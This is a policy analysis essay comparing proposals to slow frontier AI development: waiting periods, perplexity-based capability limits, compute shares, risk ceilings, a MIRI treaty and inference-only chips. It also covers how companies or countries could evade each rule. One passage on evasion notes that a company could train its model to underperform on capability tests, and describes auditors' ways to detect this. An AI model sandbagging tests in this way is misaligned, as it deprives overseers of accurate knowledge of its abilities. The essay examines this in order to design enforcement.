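Amodei wants Congress to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Under his proposal, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days.

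If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day it began using the model, such a law would have kept the model out of capability research until some time between 25 April and 25 May. The rule would matter more if automated research became very fast. If each model could build a better one in two weeks, a company might get through 26 generations in a year without the rule, but fewer than five if it had to wait at least 60 days after each one.

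The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "much more capable". A company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. The agency could prevent this by measuring improvement since the last wait instead of since the last model.

Amodei would also let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. An agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values. Regulators could delay a model much longer than the waiting period would, and the company would no longer decide when to resume. The rule would apply only to frontier developers. In June Anthropic had proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion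 a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if it shares their goals. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year.

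OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Perplexity is 10 when the model can narrow the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, and it would be 1 if the model always predicted the correct token with certainty.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the perplexity scores of the company's models as logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely candidates, and the mathematics model's to choosing among about 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and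 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki acknowledges perplexity's weaknesses. Scores depend on the text used, and he reports results on OpenAI's internal code. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. Perplexity also measures only pretraining, so it misses gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have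 allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Perplexity may be practical to compare across companies. Microsoft AI ran its own base model on OpenAI's test data and scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). But perplexity can't separate benefits from hazards. Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity both emerged below 0.8, so a limit at that level would have held back both.

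*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI is also describing an industry standard, so Congress would have to make it law before it could bind a company that disagreed.

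### Compute shares, older models and a ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, offers four options. The simplest is to stop improving frontier models until the government can enforce something better.

Rules could also set minimum shares of compute. A company might have to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making its models more capable. The customer share puts benefits first more directly than any of the other proposals, because it moves chips from building stronger models to running existing ones for customers. It also lets the company keep earning money during the delay, so the company has less reason to break the rule.

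The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. If a company secretly used its safety compute to improve its models, it would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors.

Alternatively, the government could let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for AI research until late November 2026. The public would usually get access to a model before that model helped build its successor. The rule would also delay progress most if AI research became very fast, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose the rule.

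The AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk if the government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. A company could continue at full speed if it showed that this was safe, or it could stay under the ceiling by using a safer but less efficient method.

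A 1% monthly risk of catastrophe is very high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A monthly ceiling also does not limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. Over 30 months, it would be about 60%. The ceiling therefore makes sense only if it falls over time or if companies spend most months well below it.

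| Proposed rule | What it mainly delays | What inspectors must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Using a new model to build the next | Which model researchers use, and for what |
| Power to block | Training or using a model past a threshold | Capabilities and the strength of safeguards |
| Perplexity limit | Pretraining a better base model | Predictions on a shared set of text |
| Minimum compute shares | Capability research of all kinds | How the company uses its chips |
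| Nine-month rule | AI's help with AI research | The age and use of each model |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Any work that is too risky | The probability of catastrophe |

### How compute turns into capability and danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts the clock when AI can do all of the company's programming and stops it when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 45% on customers and 5% on safety, and the whole period takes 18 months. The main equation is

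pace of progress = research productivity × √(share for capability research × total compute).

Research productivity rises as the models improve, because they help with the research. The speed of research grows with the square root of research compute, so a company needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast.

Suppose a law cuts the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 12.5%. Research compute falls to a quarter of what it was, so progress at any given level of capability is half as fast, and 37.5% of the company's compute becomes available for customers and safety. But Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. After a year the company has four times as much compute, so 12.5% of it is as much as 50% was at the start. Progress is then back to its old pace, though it would be twice as fast without the law. To keep the pace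 at half its original level, the law would have to lower the share to about 3% by then, and further still if better models had made research more productive.

For the same reason, Gan's equation implies that a constant 12.5% share would stretch the 18 months to about 27, not to 36. A 5% share, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would stretch them to about 33. The group's modelling assumes that safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would shorten this to about 28 months. The group wants regulators to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares.

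Gan's other main equation describes the danger:

monthly hazard = (danger of existing models + danger per step forward × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Existing models remain dangerous for as long as they are in use, because they have repeated chances to act against their developers' intentions. Each stronger model adds danger because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and 0.69 units of it halve the hazard.

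Slowing down without doing more safety research can therefore make things worse for a while. Suppose a stretch of progress takes six months and each source of danger adds 1% a month at the start. At Gan's assumed rate of safety learning, the total hazard over the stretch is about 9.4%. If a law doubles the time to 12 months, the total rises to 11.2%, because people live with the existing models for longer. If the company also raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the total falls to 8.7%. The larger benefit comes later, because safety knowledge from this stretch would cut the hazard at every later capability level by 81%, compared with 40% at full speed.

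Gan calls his calibration illustrative. He takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes several other values. His results can show how the rules interact, but they are not forecasts or independent evidence that AI is this dangerous.

### Can a law limit both risk and delay?

A government would probably want to promise that risk will stay below some ceiling and that the delay will be too short for a foreign rival to take the lead. Gan shows that the government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is.

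In his example, without new safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take almost six halvings. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a company that used all its compute for safety could halve the hazard about every 2.9 months and would need just over 17 months in total. With a maximum delay of one year, it has 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule could ensure that the company met both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

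Gan finds that one plan comes close to this minimum. The company spends the first part of the delay only on safety research, and then develops its models on the normal schedule. If it starts a year late, it can keep to that schedule with one eighth of its compute, because it has so many more chips by then. In the version that puts the rest into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. But customers get nothing for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13% of the services' value.

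This plan puts safety first and benefits last. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose about 4% over five years.

A company could also take some compute from customers for safety research, without changing its development schedule. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that giving up about two months' worth of services, mostly early on, would reduce the risk from 75% to 51%. Whether the compute should come from customers or capability research depends on whether the company can turn its research chips over to customers once development is finished. If it can, slowing research makes customers wait longer for those chips, and so hurts them more than if it can't.

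The current division of compute also matters. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on compute went to something other than serving paying customers. He finds that when research takes that much, it is the cheaper place to cut. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% rule, such a company would have to multiply customers' share of its compute by about two and a half. It might have to lower its prices to find enough demand, which would benefit customers but reduce the revenue that makes the delay bearable.

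### Why one company's restraint achieves less

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American companies competing for commercial leadership. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, companies that race finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 4.1% chance under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

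If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than if every company did. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety without limiting its speed would lower the risk only to about 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord signed in September will not slow the race, because it provides for audits but leaves companies just as much to gain from going faster.

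He set the strength of competition in the model so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The result therefore depends on the assumption that competition explains their speed, which the model does not establish. The common rule also does not account for foreign rivals. It would cause a delay of more than four years, while the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could accept a delay of about one year.

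### Evasion and measurement

Compute is easier to measure than risk, but a company could disguise research as customer service. It might sell computing time to a friendly firm, let that firm use the company's models to generate training data, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and having auditors check that the customers are real. Companies could also generate training data before the rule took effect and use it afterwards.

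To enforce a waiting period, inspectors must judge what researchers are doing. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some of that code helps train the next model and some only runs the business, but a tool that speeds up all the company's computers helps with both. Inspectors would face the same difficulty in applying the exemption for safety work. The AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if companies abused them.

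To get around a capability limit, a company could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests. Auditors might detect this by training the model further on the same tasks to see what it can really do, and by having other AI systems search the company's records for signs of cheating.

Written risk assessments are probably the easiest to game. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz supports requiring them but doubts that anyone can specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to manipulate. He points out that Anthropic already has two safety frameworks, one written to comply with California's law and the other, its scaling policy, which it treats as the real one. A regulator with the power to stop training could reject an evasive report, but it would need staff who could recognise one.

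### Who would control the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that strict rules would let companies with large legal teams shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about keeping AI under control, doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

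Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, claims that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It exaggerates in describing them all as controlled by Anthropic and its associates, since METR takes no money from AI companies. But few people outside the industry have the skills to audit a frontier model, and many of those who do probably have friends or former colleagues at the companies they would inspect. Regulators have the same kind of ties to banks and drug companies, sometimes with bad results.

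How much a rule favours incumbents depends on its form. A fixed limit on capability hurts the leader most, because competitors can catch up while it waits at the limit. Equal compute shares preserve the companies' ranking, since the company with the most chips still has the most for research. A new laboratory with no customers might also be unable to comply with equal shares unless the law exempted small companies. Amodei would exempt them, which weakens the claim that his rules would keep newcomers out, at least until they grew too large for the exemption.

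A government could also abuse its power to punish companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks its risk ceiling would be especially vulnerable to this, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A compute share is the same for every company, so favouritism would be easier to spot. This seems a strong reason to begin with the cruder compute rule, even if a risk ceiling would work better under honest and competent officials.

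### Losing the lead to China

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A slowdown would leave China less to copy and give American companies time to improve their security. Without better security, China might steal a dangerous model soon after an American company built it. On this view, a short delay could even lengthen the lead at the point where it matters most. That is possible, but only if the companies improve their security in the meantime.

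Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that if a foreign rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling and a rule that researchers must use older models both reduce the danger from American AI but raise the danger for the world. These rules slow development mostly near the end, when the models are most capable, so the rival can catch up just as its own models become very dangerous. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

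The AI Futures Project has good reason to prefer a late slowdown, because the risk is greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research. If only American companies were developing frontier AI, slowing down late would probably be best, but with a foreign rival close behind, that may be the most dangerous time to do it. Gan's result depends on assumptions about how fast the rival learns from the leader and how careful the rival is, but it shows that a government cannot choose the best domestic rule without considering what other countries will do.

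### Preparing to slow down, or legislating now

Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, don't think the evidence yet justifies slowing AI. They want the government to prepare in ways that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. The government could require companies to reveal how much of their research AI does, hire experts who can understand what the companies report, and pay for technology to verify compliance with future limits.

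If a slowdown became necessary, Fist and Khan would restrict only the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds set in advance. The government would encourage companies to shift people and compute towards safety and towards spreading existing AI through the economy. Fist and Khan think this could produce more benefits than letting companies concentrate on their own research. They also worry that politicians in a crisis would do something much cruder, such as banning new data centres.

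Their position is close to a benefits-first plan, and setting thresholds early might win over people who expect AI never to reach them. But they also want to extend the American lead, which could encourage the research they may later want to restrict. The AI Futures Project is more confident. It would try out moderate versions of its rules now and begin slowing development aggressively once AI can replace a company's programmers. Its members' median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030.

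Several bills would go further than preparation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three as of 4 December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

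Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying the country must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Their bill, introduced in September, would also halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

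Those penalties would make the promise to wait much more believable, but the halt would end when officials had finished hiring and writing rules, whether or not anyone had learned how to make the models safe. A president could prolong the halt by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

Congress has passed none of these bills, and any still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those seats are enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but Democrats would need 60 votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate, and two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.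 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

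## Stopping training while existing AI stays in use

Most of the American proposals would let companies keep building stronger models at a slower pace. Two international designs would stop that work but let people keep using existing models. This is possible in principle because training a model needs far more chips working together than running a finished one (inference).

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that relies on limits and inspectors. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed replacing today's chips with ones that cannot practically train a new model.

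### A treaty against large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

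Inspectors could estimate the size of a run with a standard rule of thumb:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the upper limit after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Developers already go well beyond this. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm.

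The ban would apply only to new training, so hospitals and software companies could keep the AI systems they use now. They would not get better ones, and Scher and colleagues accept this as a real loss.

The draft treats existing AI as safe enough to leave in use. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies a similar treaty, would also permit inference on existing models, on the grounds that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous models did exist, inspectors would have to check what people used models for, or make sure that chips ran only approved ones. They would also have to monitor any cluster large enough to run a dangerous model, including small ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also points out that limits on training help less once somebody has trained a dangerous system.

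That condition seems more likely now than it did in 2025, because OpenAI has since rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra as critical. A treaty that left Astra in use would have to rely on OpenAI's safeguards or require monitoring of inference from the start. Existing models are likely to be more hazardous the longer governments take to sign.

### Finding and watching the chips

The coalition would ban clusters outside monitored data centres if they were more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 would need about 18 days to reach 10²² calculations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore run some experiments without permission but could not finish a forbidden training run soon enough to be useful.

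To find existing chips, governments would require owners to report them, then check the reports against manufacturers' sales records. Intelligence agencies would look for unreported chips, partly by monitoring electricity use. Monitoring works well for large sites, since 100,000 chips need more than 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. But 16 H100s would be harder to detect because they need only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice and protect employees who reported violations. A small, loyal team could stay hidden for longer than a large project because it has fewer people who might talk.

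New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that a chip factory is hard to hide, unlike a data centre. Officials could track each chip from the factory to a monitored site, but this would not help them find chips smuggled before tracking began.

At the monitored sites, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They could detect training by measuring how much data the chips exchange, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while answering a question requires only a small group to work together. A developer could evade this check with a training method that needs less communication, so *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research on training across scattered chips.

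Inspectors could also take a random sample of questions and answers, rerun the questions through the same model on a trusted computer, and check whether the answers match. In a discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one reader objects that a country would have to give its model's weights to an adversary. Another replies that researchers are working on methods that keep part of the model private.

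Even if the answers match, the chips could also have been doing other work. If a site has 250,000 chips and its customers use 60% of them, the other 100,000 may be enough for a frontier training run. Inspectors would have to account for those chips too.

Some of the enforcement might eventually be built into the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding small security circuits that would stop a chip from working without a current licence. A circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence that the regulator has signed for that number, so old licences can't be reused. If a government expelled the inspectors, the regulator could stop issuing licences and the chips would soon stop working. However, manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips, and a licence to run a chip doesn't reveal what its owner runs on it. *Hardware-Level Governance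 of AI Compute* (2026) warns that international proposals also depend on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and that neither is yet good enough for a treaty.

If a country refused to comply, the coalition could impose sanctions, deny visas and block exports of chips and the equipment for making them. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt the project, which could presumably mean sabotage or a military strike. The United States and China together could probably coerce a small country this way. Neither could safely bomb the other's data centres, so if one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other also started training again. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants relied on much the same threat in 1946.

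### Why limits on computing power wear out

According to the estimate Carlsmith cites, better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, which is equivalent to a fall of about 2.8 times a year. If the fall is threefold, then

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ 3ᵗ.

After ten years the divisor is about 59,000, so a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two. The table shows how much this result depends on the speed of progress.

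| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 412 | 2 |
| 2 times | 3,125 | 98 |
| 1.5 times | 13,169 | 1,734 |
| 1.2 times | 40,188 | 16,151 |

The top row is probably too pessimistic for a real pause. Researchers discover better methods partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips, which a pause would limit. A very large model might also not fit in the memory of two chips. But even if the number of chips needed only halved each year, 98 would be enough after a decade. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, they would cost about $3 million.

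The MIRI limits would therefore become too loose within a decade if progress continued at the threefold rate. After about six years, a permitted training run of just under 10²⁴ calculations could produce a model like Astra. After eight or nine years, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could produce one in a few months. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor gaming computers.

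Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict research as well as computing power. It would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Officials would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines several ways to check compliance. Developers could submit the code for their permitted training runs so that inspectors could look for new methods. Inspectors could review the training data, because better data also makes a model more capable. Classifiers could scan the questions, answers and tool use on every monitored chip to catch people who use AI for forbidden research.

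All these checks fail if someone develops a new method in a secret data centre and uses it there. Because inference takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody is using AI for forbidden research. They also could not detect a researcher who worked out an idea on paper, though testing the idea would usually take some chips.

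### A pause built into the chips

The October working paper proposes a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, during which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the proposal to the science magazine Nautilus.

To answer a question, a chip passes the text through a model's layers, multiplying it by the model's weights. In training, the chip also compares the result with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate gradients, which measure how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly. Training also requires the chip to store its intermediate results, and a large cluster has to keep combining the gradients from all its chips.

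Holliday and colleagues say that an inference-only chip would restrict some operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs. Designers could also make it run only models that had passed safety tests. People might still manage some training on such chips, but Holliday and colleagues think it would be too inefficient to produce a new frontier model.

It may be hard to remove enough circuitry from a chip to prevent training without spoiling it for inference, because both consist mostly of the same kind of multiplication. *Mutable Inference* (2026) describes a chip that keeps learning while it serves users. Its design adds circuits for some gradient calculations but leaves the multiplying circuits unchanged. A determined government might add similar circuits to an inference chip, or write software that performs the missing steps slowly.

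A more secure option is to build one model's weights permanently into the chip. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give such chips as an example of what factories could make during the pause in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. *Hardwired* describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1, into which the Toronto start-up Taalas has etched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared.

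The HC1 cannot train models or run a different one, but it has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust how the model behaves. Each chip holds only 8 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips at the same density.

### The chips already in use

Factories would need time to make enough inference-only chips. Until then, governments would register training-capable chips and check that their owners used them only for inference. Governments would then phase out the training-capable chips.

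Fithian expects most of the chips to be easy to find, because companies record them when they make, sell and depreciate them. A business that hid $10 million worth of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. Krueger, who is also an author of the working paper, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that the working paper's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

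The remaining 0.1% could still matter. The Hudson Institute, an American policy institute, cites an estimate that the United States will produce computing capacity equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. A thousandth of that is about 6,900 chips. A government that had all of them could train another Astra after about two and a half years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year.

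That is close to the worst case, since the missing chips would probably have many owners. The chips would also wear out. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, though part of its evidence is one unnamed Google architect's judgment about heavily used chips. Chips kept switched off would presumably last longer.

Phasing out the known chips would be the main defence against better training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, each remaining chip becomes three times as useful for forbidden training every year. Governments would have to retire two thirds of the remaining chips annually to keep total training capacity from growing. If they started with 7 million, they could keep only about 29,000 after five years and 120 after ten.

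Eichengreen and colleagues rely on removing the chips and, unlike MIRI, would not forbid the research. They acknowledge that cheating may get easier as training becomes more efficient, and that how long the pause can last depends on how fast this happens. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Preserves would let valuable research continue but might also produce discoveries that shorten the pause.

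The new chips would have to be very bad at training. If an inference-only chip could train at a thousandth of the speed of an ordinary one, a data centre with 100,000 of them would be equivalent to 100 ordinary chips. But if training efficiency tripled every year, after ten years the same data centre could train dozens of models like Astra at once. A ten-year pause would probably need chips with permanent weights, or some restrictions on research after all.

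### Who would have to agree

Both plans need the United States and China to take part. Scher and colleagues would put the two countries on an executive council that governs the treaty and could later admit others. They expect nearly every other country to join, either in return for security and access to permitted AI or under pressure from sanctions. The hardwired pause assumes that both countries would like to stop if each could confirm the other had. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining.

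The countries that supply chipmakers would have considerable power over everyone else. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. Moving each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to deliver one in secret.

China is the country most likely to get around a halt in training. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1 to 2% of American production. Fithian infers from China's shortage of hardware that China would struggle to cheat on the necessary scale, but he says only that training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips. If the number was not much higher, Huawei might make enough chips in a year for China to train another Astra after refusing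 to join the halt, though China would find it much harder to keep pace with the United States.

Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). American export controls hurt Chinese developers in the short term, but they also encourage China to build an independent supply chain, which would make a later pause harder to enforce. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that people will get around any single control and recommends combining limits on training compute with restrictions on how people use models and checks on who rents computing power. The MIRI treaty has more of these layers than the hardwired pause, but it is also more intrusive.

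### The economic cost

Under the hardwired pause, people would keep the economic benefits of inference, and new chips should deliver it efficiently, according to the proposal. Companies have little reason to build a model permanently into a chip today, because a better model will probably replace it within months. If nobody could train a better model for ten years, the chip would stay useful until it wore out. Krueger says the plan would work without "tanking the U.S. economy."

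This is a good answer for the companies and people who use AI, many of whom have yet to get much out of the models they already have. It is less reassuring for investors, who have paid for data centres and shares on the assumption that models will keep improving. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The owners of existing chips might lose less, since they could sell inference until the chips needed replacing.

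A pause would also protect whichever companies had the best models when it began, because nobody could train a competing model. This protection would give those companies a reason to support the pause, but also to resist ending it. Eichengreen and colleagues want regulators to stop the companies from exploiting their monopoly.

### Inspectors or a physical barrier

Under the MIRI treaty, the chips in monitored data centres would still be able to train AI. A government that expelled the inspectors could start training the next day and finish a run as large as Astra's in about four to six months. If factories kept supplying the monitored sites with chips, the same run would take less time each year. Gan finds that growing compute during a pause makes a secret advance possible sooner, even when everyone has complied until then. Each government would therefore have to believe the other will still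 want to admit inspectors years from now.

A government that wanted to break a completed hardwired pause would first have to make new chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. That estimate is for raising a factory's capacity, and the government might need less time, because a factory that already made advanced inference chips could switch to an old training design. The first chips would still take several months to make, and the government would have to accumulate and install perhaps 100,000 of them before it could begin training. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing and could stop deliveries of parts.

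Stopping training while existing AI stays in use is close to Schelling's example of destroying an island's military usefulness, except that the countries keep much of the economic value. It makes a promise to put economic benefits ahead of hazardous capabilities more credible because neither side has to trust the other's future intentions as much.

But this advantage comes late. In the first years, when millions of training-capable chips are still in use, the hardwired pause would depend on much the same inspections as the MIRI treaty. Fithian says the tools for this are still being developed and will take some time to become reliable. He thinks the scale of frontier training helps, because a country would find it very hard to train on 100,000 chips for months while pretending they were serving customers. That seems right for the next few years, but better training methods would then start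 to weaken this protection unless the old chips were phased out quickly enough. The two plans could work together, with inspectors watching the old chips while factories replaced them.

### Training that looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at practice tasks are inference, so inference-only chips could run them, and only the updates to the model's weights require chips that can train. If the attempts take 90% of the computing power, a cheat would need only 10,000 training-capable chips for a job that would otherwise need 100,000. An inspector who checked only that the other chips were running inference would not notice anything wrong.

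Chips with permanent weights make reinforcement learning harder, because the attempts a model learns from normally have to come from its latest version. But if the chips accept adapters, someone could calculate a new adapter on a few hidden training chips, load it into thousands of inference chips, and repeat. Designers could make the chips accept only approved adapters, but customers would then lose an easy way to adapt a model to their own work.

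Developers can also get better results from an existing model without changing it, for example by letting it reason for longer or by having many copies work together. A ban on training doesn't prevent this, so the hazards of existing models could grow during either pause.

### Freedom of research

A ban on some kinds of machine learning research would go much further than the rules on recombinant DNA, which let scientists think and write about anything they liked. Nuclear physics provides a precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. But that law mostly affected people in government laboratories. Far more people work on AI, and a discovery that makes ordinary software faster may also make training cheaper.

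*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk would be smaller than on the present course.

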